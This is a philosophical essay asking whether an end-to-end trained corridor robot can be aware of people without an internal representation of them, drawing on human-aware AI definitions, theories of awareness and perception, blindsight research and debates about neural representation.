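# Can a System Be Aware of People Without Representing Them?

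## The question and where it comes from

Engineers call an AI system "human-aware" when it is designed to take the people around it into account. Researchers use the label for robots that share buildings with the public, planning software that works with a human team, and assistants that explain their decisions. Its meaning is disputed, and systems that learn make the dispute harder to settle. A robot can learn to turn sensor readings directly into movement and behave well around people, even though nobody built a representation of a person into it. Whether such a robot is aware of people depends on what awareness is and on what training produced inside the robot.

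Two imagined robots, A and B, deliver parcels along the same office corridor. Their bodies are identical: each has a wheeled base and a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. A woman walks towards Robot A, a little to its right. The robot slows, moves left, leaves her about a metre of room and speeds up again once she has passed. The next day she meets Robot B in the same spot, and its movements look the same as Robot A's.

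The robots differ in how they work inside. Robot A runs a detector over each scan. When the detector finds a cluster of points that moves like a walking person, it adds an entry to a list, such as "3 metres ahead, 0.4 metres to the right, approaching at 1.2 metres per second". A planner uses the list to predict where she will be over the next few seconds and picks a path that keeps clear of her. Robot B has no detector or list. It feeds the last few scans into a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings called weights, which outputs wheel commands. Its engineers adjusted the weights until the commands were good.

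Which of the two robots is aware of her? One could say that only Robot A is, because an engineer can point to the entry about her in its memory. One could about as easily say that both are, because both gave her as much room as a considerate person would have.

Both designs have real counterparts. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) divides earlier work on robots in crowds in much the same way. Many of the best planners start from the exact position and velocity of every person nearby. Methods that work from raw sensor data often treat people as moving geometric shapes, and the paper argues that these methods avoid collisions well but have poor social behaviour. The paper's own system, JESSI, is a hybrid. A single network turns laser scans into wheel commands, but unlike Robot B,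 it has a module in the middle that estimates where each person is and how fast they are moving. This module was trained on the true positions of simulated pedestrians.

### Freedman's question

Richard Freedman, an AI researcher at the company SIFT, asked in *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI* (2022) whether machine learning can extract awareness of people from data. Suppose that someone observes only the inputs and outputs of a human-aware process and finds patterns that reproduce the mapping. Are those patterns also aware of the human? Freedman compared this to the Chinese Room, the philosopher John Searle's 1980 argument that a person could answer questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding any Chinese. Freedman also asked whether input data that describe people would be enough to make a learned system human-aware, and left both questions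 to researchers who study AI for human-robot interaction.

Robot B could come about in just the way that Freedman describes. Engineers run Robot A for a month and log every scan together with the wheel command that followed it. Leaving aside walls and destinations, write $h$ for Robot A's detector, which turns a scan $x$ into a list of people, and $g$ for its planner, which turns the list into a command. Robot A's command is then $g(h(x))$. The engineers take a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ and adjust the weights to make the total error over the logged scans as small as they can:

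$$\sum_i \left\| f_\theta(x_i) - g(h(x_i)) \right\|^2$$

The log contains scans and commands but not the list $h(x_i)$, which Robot A computed on the way to each command and then discarded, so the network never receives the list. If training goes well, $f_\theta$ matches Robot A on the logged scans and perhaps on similar new ones. Robot A is the human-aware process (if it is one), and $f_\theta$ is the pattern that emulates it.

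Engineers do this kind of copying. Van Der Meer and colleagues first train JESSI's decision-making part to imitate an existing planner that works from people's positions and velocities, then let it improve by trial and error. The copying matters to the comparison with Searle, but the puzzle would arise without it. If the engineers had trained Robot B by trial and error from the start, with penalties for collisions, there would have been no human-aware original, and the same doubt would apply to the finished network.

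### Three definitions of human-aware AI

Some of the disagreement over Robot B is about what "human-aware" means. IJCAI, a major AI conference, took human-aware AI as its theme in 2016, but Freedman observes that neither the conference nor the talks and articles that followed formally defined it. For a student research challenge, Freedman described it as "AI that thinks about people", and admits that the phrase is loose. If "thinks" is read strictly, Robot B doesn't qualify, and perhaps Robot A doesn't either, because it only extends a line from a position and a velocity. If the word is read loosely, any computation with information about people qualifies, so Robot B's case depends on whether its network uses such information or only information about nearby surfaces. Nobody can tell which by watching the robot drive past one pedestrian. Freedman holds that a system's workings matter as much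 as its inputs and outputs, because a random number generator can pass a simple test on outputs.

Subbarao Kambhampati set a stricter standard in a 2018 presidential address to AAAI, a scientific society for AI. When two people work on a task together, each forms a rough model of the other's goals and capabilities, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, argues that AI agents must take such mental models into account when they interact with people. The agent needs to estimate the person's goals and capabilities, and also what the person believes about the agent's goals and capabilities.

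Kambhampati's example is a search-and-rescue robot with a remote human commander. Both start with the same map. The robot then finds debris blocking the shortest route, which the commander expects it to take. It can clear the debris and go the expected way, which takes a lot of effort, or it can take a different route and tell the commander about the blockage. To choose well, the robot needs an estimate of what the commander expects, because its own updated map does not show that a detour will look strange to someone with the old one.

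Others define the term in nearly the same way. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, write that successful agents must acquire, maintain and use mental models of people. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, call a robot human-aware if it has models of human cognition and social behaviour that let it interpret what people do.

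Robot B seems not to meet the definition, because nobody gave it a model of that kind. Robot A may not meet it either. Its list contains nothing about where the woman wants to go or what she expects the robot to do, so it qualifies only if a forecast that she will keep walking in a straight line counts as a very poor model of her intentions. The forecast might count, because Kambhampati allows models of people that range from full causal specifications to shallow, correlational ones, some of which the agent learns from past interactions. But then Robot B might qualify too, since its weights capture correlations between people's movements and good wheel commands. Anyone who wants to admit shallow models and still exclude Robot B has to say what else a model needs. One candidate is that it be a distinct state that the rest of the system reads, as Robot A's planner reads the list.

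A third definition depends on what a system's designers considered. Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan (2024), in *Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making*, surveyed recent work under the label and proposed that a system is human-aware if its designers explicitly acknowledge that it will interact with people and take that interaction into account in the design. They do not require an explicit model of human behaviour, so designers who consider one and decide it is unnecessary for their purpose may still have built a human-aware system. Whether the system works well around people is a separate question, which Tulli and colleagues would settle through studies with human subjects.

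Both robots pass easily, provided that Robot B's engineers had pedestrians in mind. The rule seems sensible for sorting a research literature, which is what Tulli and colleagues wanted, but it has an odd consequence as an account of awareness. Suppose a different team set out to build a robot for a warehouse with moving machinery and no people, and by chance arrived at exactly Robot B's weights. Robot B would be human-aware and the warehouse robot would not, although the two run the same computation and would treat the woman in the corridor identically. So the definition describes how a system came about, but someone who asks whether Robot B is aware of *her* probably wants to know about the robot itself.

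The choice of definition matters in practice because people adjust their behaviour to what they think a machine takes in. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that people may treat a machine as human-like when it is not human-aware at all, or as a simple tool when it is modelling them. A pedestrian who assumes that Robot B has noticed her may step in front of it.

### Policies, end-to-end learning and two senses of "model"

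In machine learning, a policy is the rule that determines what a system does based on what it has sensed. Both robots have one. The term covers any such rule, whether it is a stored list of responses or involves a long search through possible futures.

Unlike Robot A, Robot B uses end-to-end learning, in which engineers train one network to turn raw sensor input into action, with no hand-designed stage in between. A well-known early example is *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), in which a team at the chip company NVIDIA trained a network to turn the pixels from a single front-facing camera directly into steering commands. The only training signal was the steering angle that a human driver had chosen. An older approach would have split the job into detecting lane markings, planning a path and controlling the wheel, much as Robot A detects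 people and then plans around them. The NVIDIA team argued that training everything at once lets the internal parts adapt to the final task instead of to intermediate goals that people picked.

People in the field would call both NVIDIA's network and Robot B's network models. This causes a good deal of confusion, because the word has two senses. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines a model as any mathematical construct that processes input data and returns output. This is the fitted sense, in which a model is a function whose settings someone has adjusted to data so that its outputs depend on its inputs in the right way. The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) instead defines a model as a physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation of a system, entity, phenomenon,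 process or data. This is close to the stand-in sense, in which a model is something inside a system that stands for a thing in the world and helps to predict it. A model railway and Robot A's list are both models in this sense.

A system can model people in the fitted sense and have no stand-in for them. Here is about the smallest example that works. Let $d$ be the shortest distance in the current scan, and let $L$ and $R$ be the average clearance on the robot's left and right, all in metres. The robot sets its speed $v$ and its rate of turn to the left $\omega$ by

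$$v = k_1 d, \qquad \omega = k_2 (L - R)$$

Engineers record a skilled human operator steering the robot past several hundred pedestrians, and they choose the $k_1$ and $k_2$ that best reproduce the operator's commands. Suppose they get 0.4 and 0.3. When a woman comes within 1.5 metres on the right, with 3 metres of clearance to the left and 2 to the right, the robot gives way to her by slowing to 0.6 metres per second and turning left at 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees) per second. The two constants come entirely from data about passing people, and in the fitted sense the rule is a model of how to pass them. Yet nothing in the rule stands for a person. At most, $d$ stands for the distance to the nearest surface, and a pillar in the same place would produce the same numbers.

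One argument for calling Robot B human-aware fails because it uses "model" in two senses. The argument is that human-aware systems have models of people, Robot B is a model trained on encounters with people, and therefore Robot B is human-aware. In the first premise, if it comes from Kambhampati, "model" means a stand-in, and in the second it means a fitted function. Some writers on human-aware AI use the word more loosely. Tulli and colleagues say that "model" is for them a heuristic for talking about agents, with no claim about the processes inside. They apply it even to systems that run only on reflexive rules, so in their usage the two-constant robot would have a model too.

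### Not built in, or not there

Although that argument fails, Robot B may still have a stand-in for the woman. Its engineers did not put one in, but training may have produced one. A network with many weights can do far more than the two-constant rule, and one way to produce good commands around people is to work out where they are.

Training can even encourage a network to develop some internal trace of people. In the scoring scheme that Van Der Meer and colleagues use, the robot loses 0.5 points for colliding with a person and 0.05 for colliding with an obstacle. It also loses points for coming uncomfortably close to a person. Suppose that Robot B's engineers had trained it by trial and error under the same scheme. The simulator would label which shapes were people, but the network would receive only scans and scores. Responding differently to a person and a pillar would help the network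 score well, so training would tend to make it pick up whatever in the scans distinguishes them. This is a reason to expect an internal trace of people, but not proof of one, since the network might score nearly as well by using a mix of cruder cues.

NVIDIA's steering network gives some early evidence that end-to-end training can have such effects. Bojarski and colleagues reported that it had learned to detect useful road features, though they never explicitly trained it to detect, for instance, the outline of a road. A year later, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for finding which parts of an image most influenced the steering. These included lane markings, road edges and other cars, as well as things the engineers would have struggled to anticipate, such as bushes along the roadside.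 But the finding that a car's pixels affect the steering is weaker than it may sound, because the pedestrian also affects the two-constant robot.

Stronger candidates have turned up since. *What Does It Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) contrasts systems whose designers supplied a model of the world, so its location is known, with systems that learned to act without being given one. Some of the latter, trained to navigate, have developed what look like internal maps, so the lack of a designed model is not evidence that a system has no representation. The paper also warns against inferring a model from perfect performance. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and it seems unhelpful to credit that program with a model of the game.

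Two questions about Robot B therefore remain open. The first is what awareness of a person requires. *Just aware enough* (2026), a proposal for evaluating artificial systems, treats awareness as the capacity to process, store, retrieve and use information for goal-directed action, and distinguishes it from consciousness. Robot B clearly processes and uses information from its scans. It is less clear whether the robot stores and retrieves any, or whether the information is about a person. Some people would also say that awareness requires more than all of this.

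The other question is how we could tell whether a system represents people. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) gives a formal version of the difficulty, which is that when several internal solutions fit the training task without error, we cannot tell them apart by their performance on it. One solution might track the woman in the corridor, and another might be an elaborate variant of the two-constant rule.

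## What being aware of a person can mean

Robot B slows down and moves left when the woman approaches, so its behaviour depends on her in at least one sense. Let $x$ be the scan that the robot takes with her in the corridor, and $x'$ the scan that it would have taken at the same moment if the corridor had been empty. The network's output differs between the two:

$$f_\theta(x) \neq f_\theta(x')$$

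This is mere sensitivity, the weakest sense of being aware of a person. An automatic door has it, and so does the two-constant robot, which steers only by clearance. A stricter version would also require the output to differ between the woman and a pillar of the same width in the same place. But that isn't much harder to achieve. A burglar alarm that detects body heat ignores pillars and goes off for people and large dogs, yet hardly anyone would say that it is aware of the burglar, except as a figure of speech.

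### Awareness as access to information

People often use "aware" and "conscious" interchangeably. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers (1995) recommended keeping "consciousness" for experience, such as the felt quality of red or the smell of mothballs. A system has experience if there is something it is like to be that system. "Awareness" would then cover what a system can do with information, such as attending to it, reporting it or using it to control behaviour. Chalmers expects science to explain awareness by finding the mechanisms that perform these functions. That would still leave what he calls the hard problem, which is to explain why experience accompanies any of them.

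Ned Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguished phenomenal consciousness, which is experience, from access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and action. Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, quotes Block's definition, under which a state is access-conscious if having it makes a representation of its content ready for use as a premise in reasoning and in the rational control of action and speech. The system need not be using the representation at the moment.

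Robot B can't speak, so it fails the last condition. That seems a poor reason to exclude it, since babies and dogs would fail too, and Block treats verbal report as a rule of thumb more than a strict requirement. The condition about reasoning is more interesting. Robot A's planner can combine an entry in the list (she is 3 metres ahead, walking towards the robot at 1.2 metres per second) with the robot's own speed of 0.8 metres per second, and calculate that they will meet in 1.5 seconds. The entry serves as something like a premise, and nobody knows of anything in Robot B that does the same.

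Block's definition also requires a representation. If no state inside Robot B stands for the woman, then Robot B has no access awareness of her, however well it drives. Block has since loosened the definition, but it still requires a representation. According to Hill's *Perceptual Consciousness* (2022), that representation now only has to be available to a broad range of higher cognitive processes, including planning, problem solving and forming memories.

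*Availability* (Chalmers, 1997) proposes a variant that suits machines better, in which a content counts if it is directly available to guide a wide range of behaviours, especially deliberate ones. This puts less weight on rationality, because people whose reasoning is impaired probably don't experience any less. "Directly" excludes information that a person could retrieve only with some effort. The content doesn't have to be used, only available. For example, someone absorbed in a book may not notice the drilling outside, even though they could have acted on that information all along.

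Robot B has difficulty with this version because of the range of behaviours it requires. Suppose the building's manager wants the robots to say "excuse me" when somebody is in the way, and to count the people they pass. For Robot A, an engineer can write a few lines of code that read the list. For Robot B, the engineer would have to find out whether the network carries the information anywhere, and then train another component to extract it. That looks like the effortful retrieval that Chalmers meant to exclude. Even if training did give Robot B an internal trace of the woman, the trace might be available only to the wheels. Robot A does only somewhat better as it stands, since only its planner reads the list, but other parts could read it without any change to the list itself.

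### Aware of her, or aware that someone is there

Suppose a man looks out of his window on a foggy evening and mistakes his neighbour, who is standing still by the gate, for a post. Is he aware of her? He sees her, but he has no idea that anybody is there.

Fred Dretske's *Conscious Experience* (1993) separates these two cases by distinguishing the perceptual experience of an object from a perceptual belief about it. Philosophers often call the first thing-awareness and the second fact-awareness. In Dretske's example, two figures, Alpha and Beta, are alike except for a single spot. Someone can look at both and see the spot without noticing that the figures differ. That person is aware of the spot but not of the fact that it makes the figures differ. Similarly, the man at the window is aware of a thing that is a person, but he is not aware that it is a person.

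"Aware of a person" can mean either, and I suspect that a good part of the disagreement over Robot B comes from this.

Thing-awareness in Dretske's sense is a conscious experience, so a machine without experience has none. If we drop the requirement of experience, thing-awareness is just a state that carries information about some object, which may happen to be a person. Robot B has such a state, and so does the two-constant robot, since the shortest distance in its scan may well be the distance to the woman. Fact-awareness takes more, because the system must at least sort people from other things and be capable of sorting them wrongly. Robot A does this crudely. If a cleaner leaves a tall trolley rolling down the corridor and the detector adds a person to the list, the list is false. It is still open whether anything in Robot B could be false in that way.

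The difference also matters for safety. Unlike a post, a person may stop to tie a shoelace or turn back for something she forgot. A robot that is aware only of an object at 2 metres has no reason to leave room for such changes, unless its training happened to make it leave room around every object.

### Burge's line between registering and perceiving

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that representation begins with perception, well below the level of belief. He classes much of what a nervous system does with stimulation as only sensory registration, in which a state varies reliably with something outside, and the animal may benefit from this, but the state isn't about anything. For Burge, perception begins with what psychologists call perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a thing as the same while the stimulation from it changes. A white shirt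 looks white at noon and at dusk, though the light reaching the eye is very different, and a friend who walks away doesn't appear to shrink.

Perceptual states, unlike mere sensory states, can be correct or incorrect. According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), Burge denies that reliable causation, information processing, or covariation that serves a biological purpose can substitute for perceptual states. In *Perception*, Burge also distinguishes perceiving from sensing and from the kind of representation that information theory describes.

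Suppose a robot has a laser scanner at shin height that takes a reading every half degree, and the woman's lower leg is 12 centimetres wide. At 3 metres the leg spans about 2.3 degrees of the scan and gives four or five readings. At 1 metre it spans about 6.9 degrees and gives about fourteen. Constancy requires the robot to treat these as the same leg, so it has to do something equivalent to multiplying the distance by the angle in radians, which gives 0.12 metres both times (3 × 0.04 and 1 × 0.12).

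Changes in the angle of view are harder to handle. From the front, the woman is two clusters of points side by side. From the side, one leg hides the other, and the clusters merge and separate as she walks. The robot has to count all of these as one person. Lighting is hardly a problem, because the scanner supplies its own light. The distances come out much the same by day and by night, although dark trousers reflect less of the beam. This is a merit of the scanner rather than the network.

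Then there is the robot's own movement. If the robot turns left, the woman slides to the right in the scan without having moved. Let the robot be at $(x_R, y_R)$, facing in direction $\psi$, and let the woman be at distance $r$ and at angle $\phi$ from straight ahead, with angles to the left positive. Her position in the corridor is

$$X = x_R + r\cos(\psi + \phi), \qquad Y = y_R + r\sin(\psi + \phi)$$

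Suppose she stands still, 3 metres ahead of the robot. At the start, $r = 3$ and $\phi = 0$, so her position is (3, 0). The robot then drives forward 1 metre and turns left by 0.3 radians. Now $r = 2$ and $\phi = -0.3$. Both readings have changed, but the formula gives $X = 1 + 2\cos(0) = 3$ and $Y = 2\sin(0) = 0$, the same position as before.

The two-constant robot has no such constancy. The shortest distance $d$ shrinks by a metre per second whether she walks towards the parked robot at that speed or the robot drives towards her at that speed while she stands still, so the rule responds identically to both. Robot B receives the information it would need to tell them apart, because the walls also shift from one scan to the next when the robot moves, but stay put when only she does. Its weights may or may not use that information.

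An engineer could look for constancy in how the robot drives by checking whether it leaves the woman the same metre of room when it scans her from the front or the side, and whether or not it is turning at the time. This is a better sign than identical commands, since the robot ought to slow down more for someone close. Robot B's design also limits how long it can keep track of her. If its last few scans cover half a second and she spends two seconds behind a pillar, nothing about her is left in the network's input. Robot A can keep her entry in the list and predict that she will come out on the other side. Constancy doesn't strictly require keeping track of someone out of sight, but doing so is a large part of what people would expect from a robot that is aware of them.

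According to a review of *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge's arguments focus too much on vision and neglect how other senses work. This objection seems especially relevant to robots, because a visual system has to infer distance from indirect cues, while a laser scanner measures it. A robot with a scanner can therefore skip some of the processing that makes visual constancy an achievement, and it isn't clear whether such a robot meets Burge's criterion for representation.

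A system may easily cross this line without coming any closer to being aware of people. An engineer could add the position formula to the two-constant robot in an afternoon. The robot would then assign the nearest surface a stable place in the corridor, but it would still treat the woman and a pillar alike. It might perceive something, but it couldn't be right or wrong about whether that thing was a person.

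### Experience and the case of blindsight

None of this settles whether Robot B has any experience. Chalmers suggests that availability for global control and experience go together, at least in the cases we are familiar with. But those cases are mainly human, and Chalmers also holds that one can coherently imagine a system that works exactly as a person does and has no experience. Researchers have proposed indicators of consciousness to look for inside an AI system, which is a better way to find out than watching a robot drive down a corridor.

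Human patients might help answer a narrower question, whether a person can move skilfully around things without experiencing them. People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, often say they see nothing in the affected part of their visual field. Some can still point to things there, or guess correctly which way something is moving. Researchers call this blindsight.

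A physician known as TN lost his visual cortex on both sides to two strokes at the age of 52. *Looming sensitive cortical regions without V1 input* describes a test in which researchers flashed small white circles, some steady and some flickering, at 64 positions on a screen. TN could not report any of them. He uses a cane to get around. For *Intact navigation skills after bilateral loss of striate cortex*, Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues (2008) put various barriers along a long corridor and filmed TN as he walked down it unaided, avoiding them all. In Scientific American's *Uncanny Sight in the Blind*, a member of the team recalls that TN sidled between a wastepaper basket and the wall and went around a camera tripod, without knowing that the obstacles were there or that he had done anything special to avoid them.

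TN looks much like Robot B, turning light into good steering without producing a report about what is in the way. But TN was avoiding furniture, so his walk isn't direct evidence about awareness of people.

Burra, Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2013), in *Amygdala Activation for Eye Contact Despite Complete Cortical Blindness*, came closer to that. They scanned TN's brain while showing him six computer-generated faces that looked either straight at him or to one side. His right amygdala, a brain structure that responds to emotional and threatening things, reacted more strongly to the faces that looked at him. In a separate test, he had to guess whether each face was looking at him. He was right 49% of the time in the first session and 48% in the second, about what chance would give. In the last session, the researchers told him to go with his gut feeling, and he was right 57% of the time,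 just short of statistical significance.

TN's brain distinguished eye contact from averted gaze, but TN could do little or nothing with the distinction. Training might likewise leave some trace of people in Robot B's network that has no influence on the wheels, and that would hardly count as awareness of people in any useful sense. The finding about TN comes from only one patient. Ten sighted men of about his age showed the same difference in brain activity as a group, but only two of them showed it reliably as individuals.

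#### Is blindsight really blind?

In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, Ian Phillips (2021) argues that people with blindsight do have conscious vision, but that it is so poor and strange that they don't report it. He uses signal detection theory, which treats any report as depending on both sensitivity and a criterion. Sensitivity ($d'$) measures how far apart the internal signals are when a stimulus is present and when it is absent. The criterion ($c$) measures how strong a signal has to be before the person says yes. A neutral criterion is 0, and a cautious one is higher.

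Much of the evidence comes from a patient called GY, who is blind in the right half of his visual field. When experimenters asked GY whether a stimulus was present, his criterion was about 1.87, which is very cautious. Suppose that his sensitivity was 1. On the standard assumptions, with $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that he says yes when there is a stimulus is

$$\Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) = \Phi(0.5 - 1.87) \approx 0.09$$

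If the experimenters instead show a stimulus in one of two intervals and make him choose between them, he only has to compare two signals, and caution doesn't come into it. The chance that he chooses correctly is

$$\Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.71) \approx 0.76$$

He would say there was no stimulus about nine times in ten and still pick the right interval about three times in four, using a single signal for both answers. If that signal is a faint conscious experience, this pattern doesn't require unconscious vision.

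Phillips also points out that GY's answers depend on the wording of the question. In an experiment by Stoerig and Barth, GY hardly ever pressed a button when told to press if he *saw* something in his blind field. When told to press if he was *aware* of something, he responded to the same stimuli across substantial parts of that field. Phillips notes that TN's case is controversial, but that the walk looks like spontaneous, voluntary behaviour. That is awkward for those who call blindsight unconscious because patients never act on it unprompted.

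Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, reply that caution can't explain everything. They cite an experiment that used weaker stimuli on GY's good side so that he performed equally well on both. He reported awareness on 43% of trials on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet money on his answers for either side, so he wasn't being more cautious about the blind side in general. But his high bets tracked his correct answers less well on the blind side. It is as if he knew that he usually did well but couldn't tell when. Michel and Lau accept that patients may have a vague sense that something happened, but argue that this can't explain how a patient tells one specific feature from another.

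Phillips responds to the matched performance by arguing that equal scores need not come from equal experiences. A colour-blind driver may know that a traffic light means stop from the position of the lamp, while another driver may know it only from the colour. If GY's blind side gives him something so unlike ordinary sight that he doesn't count it as seeing, he might well set a different criterion for it. The betting result seems to me to rule out a general habit of caution, but not a different criterion for his blind side. Michel and Lau object that people aren't normally so flexible about using different criteria in different places, and that supposing a hidden experience only to explain the missing reports is ad hoc.

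I don't think the dispute is settled, and neither outcome would help much with Robot B. If Michel and Lau are right, good performance is poor evidence of experience even in humans. If Phillips is right, the best-known human example of skill without experience is gone. But the case for experience in GY rests largely on what he says when asked the right way, so most of that case doesn't apply to Robot B, which doesn't say anything.

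Blindsight does bear on Burge's line, though. Phillips reports that one patient seems to have lost even basic colour constancy, and that GY appears to detect sudden changes that stand out from their surroundings, but not shapes or objects. If TN's vision is similar, he may have used something closer to the two-constant rule than to Robot A's list to get down the corridor.

### Her presence, identity, attention and beliefs

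It matters what a robot is aware of, as well as what kind of awareness it has. It might be aware that someone is present, of who she is, of what she is attending to, or of what she believes. A system can be aware of some of these and not others.

Robot A's list covers presence, but it covers identity only within a single encounter. The woman keeps the same entry throughout an encounter and gets a new one the next day. The robot cannot tell that she is Maria from accounts, who always stops to talk. A phone that unlocks for its owner's face recognises an individual, but it has no information about what that person expects or intends.

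If she has noticed the robot, she will probably step aside, but if she is reading her phone, she may walk into it. A scanner at shin height can't detect her eyes or the angle of her head, though it might detect how her inattention affects her walking. If people who read their phones walk more slowly and drift from side to side, training could teach Robot B to give slow, drifting walkers more room. Its behaviour would then depend on whether she was paying attention, without anything inside it that represented her attention. TN's amygdala should probably be interpreted in a similar way, because responding to eyes that point towards you falls far short of understanding that somebody is watching you.

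Beliefs are harder still to account for, because they can be false. Suppose Robot B passed her on the left yesterday, and she now believes it always does. Today a ladder blocks that side. To take her belief into account, a robot would have to keep what she expects separate from what its own scan contains, much as Kambhampati's rescue robot has to remember that the commander still has the old map. Psychologists' theory-of-mind experiments try to isolate this ability. Robot A doesn't have it, and Robot B's training didn't directly reward it.

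The order isn't strict, since a camera system could follow where people are looking without recognising any of them. The kind of awareness can also differ between levels. A robot might have access awareness that someone is present but mere sensitivity to her attention. So at each level, whether a robot could be aware without a representation depends on which notion of awareness we mean.

| Notion | What it demands | Representation required by definition? |
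|---|---|---|
| Mere sensitivity | Output that varies with the person | No |
| Access awareness (Block) | A representation ready for use in reasoning, action and speech | Yes |
| Availability for global control (Chalmers) | A content directly available to direct a wide range of behaviour | In effect, since something must have the content |
| Thing-awareness (Dretske) | A perceptual experience of what is in fact a person | No, though many philosophers think experiences are representations |
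| Fact-awareness (Dretske) | A belief that a person is there | Yes |
| Perception (Burge) | Constancy, in a state that can be correct or incorrect | Yes |
| Phenomenal consciousness | Something it is like to be in the state | No |

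## What representing a person requires

On Block's definition, a robot has access awareness of a woman only if something inside it represents her, and a belief that she is there requires a representation too. Cognitive scientists use "representation" to mean something inside a system that stands for something else, often outside the system (Martínez, 2025, *Mental Representation*). Robot A's list entry easily fits this definition. It is harder to say what would fit it in Robot B, which contains only units (simple elements that each pass on a number, called an activation) and the weights that connect them.

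### Covariation and the relay objection

Suppose an engineer finds a unit in Robot B that tends to be active when somebody is within 4 metres. The engineer checks 200 scans, half of them with a person in range. The unit is active in 90 of the 100 scans with a person and in 10 of the 100 without. The standard measure of how much one thing tells us about another is mutual information, which here comes to

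$$I = 1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

out of a possible 1 bit. So the unit carries information about people. But the rings of a tree carry information about its age, and trees don't represent how old they are. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) uses this example, and argues that a state can have high mutual information with something without representing it.

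One problem is that the measure can't distinguish correct representations from mistaken ones. If the unit's responses were reversed, so that it was active in 10 of the scans with a person and 90 of those without, it would still carry exactly 0.53 bits. *Use and usability* (2026) makes a similar point about a person wearing prisms that shift the view sideways. At first, this person reaches to the left for things on the right. Yet their internal states depend on what is in front of them as much as anyone else's do, so covariation gives no basis for calling those states wrong.

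Covariation also leaves it unclear what the unit is about. The unit will covary with people, pairs of leg-width shapes, things that move at walking pace, and a loss of clearance, so by this measure it represents all of them.

Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) raises a more basic objection. Scientists often call a state a representation because it responds reliably to some stimulus and then influences other states. Ramsey argues that a state that does this is only acting as a relay. Anyone who calls a state a representation has to explain how it serves as one in the system, a requirement Ramsey calls the job-description challenge.

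Dretske had tried to meet the challenge by adding the condition that the state must have become part of the system *because* it responds to that stimulus. *Review of Representation Reconsidered* (Sprevak, 2011) recounts Ramsey's counterexample, the firing pin of a gun. The pin responds reliably to the trigger, and gunmakers put it there for that reason, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger. The same may be true of Robot B's unit. When a person comes near, the unit becomes active and the wheels slow down. That explains the slowing just as well without adding that the unit represents the person.

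Ramsey does accept some representations, and contrasts them with relays by imagining two driverless cars on an S-shaped track. One has rods that stick out at the sides. When a wall pushes a rod in, the steering wheel turns away from that wall. The other car has a rudder that runs along a groove inside it, and the front wheels point wherever the rudder points. The groove has the shape of the track, so it stands in for the track, and we need that fact to explain why the car gets through. The two-constant robot is like the car with the rods. Robot A's list is like the groove, because the planner uses it as a small model of the corridor.

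Shared structure can't be the whole explanation, though. Sprevak points out that the letters of a car's registration can share a structure with the letters of a dog's name without either representing the other. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, doubts that any version of the idea can both justify the use of some representations in science and keep the concept from applying to almost everything, as its defenders want.

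Some philosophers defend the view that detectors can be representations. Sprevak argues that a detector can count as one because of its wider role. For example, a cell that responds to edges belongs to a larger model of the scene, and the animal's success depends on using that cell's activity as a surrogate for the edge. *Representation Re-construed* counts detectors as representations only in systems that we regard as organisms, which would exclude firing pins and leave the status of robots unclear. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa, in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, reply to Ramsey that nobody yet knows which properties will matter in explaining cognition, so scientists shouldn't rule detectors out in advance.

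Ramsey's objection works well against a single unit considered alone. It is weaker if the rest of the network uses the unit in ways that make sense only because the unit correlates with people, so we need to know what that kind of use involves.

### Use and the possibility of error

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) explains representation in terms of task functions. A system has a task function when it reliably produces an outcome across a range of inputs and circumstances, and a process such as natural selection or learning from feedback has stabilised that outcome. The system's internal states represent things in the world if the system performs its task by exploiting relations between those states and those things.

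Robot B passes people on either side without crowding them, whether they walk fast or slowly, and feedback during training stabilised this behaviour. If the unit's correlation with people explains how the robot does this, then the unit represents people. It can then also be wrong. If two umbrella stands left side by side activate the unit, it misrepresents them as a person.

This helps determine what the unit represents. If training penalised collisions with people far more than collisions with furniture, the unit's correlation with people would explain the robot's success better than its correlation with leg-width shapes would. But the warehouse robot has the same weights and learned among moving machines, so its matching unit would represent machines, if anything. That seems about as odd as calling only one of the two robots human-aware because of what its designers intended.

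Harding (2023) has adapted such ideas to neural networks that process language, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the three resulting criteria. For a pattern of activations to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform the task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. The second criterion excludes any unit in Robot B that tracks people but has no effect on the wheels, much like the response to eye contact in TN's amygdala.

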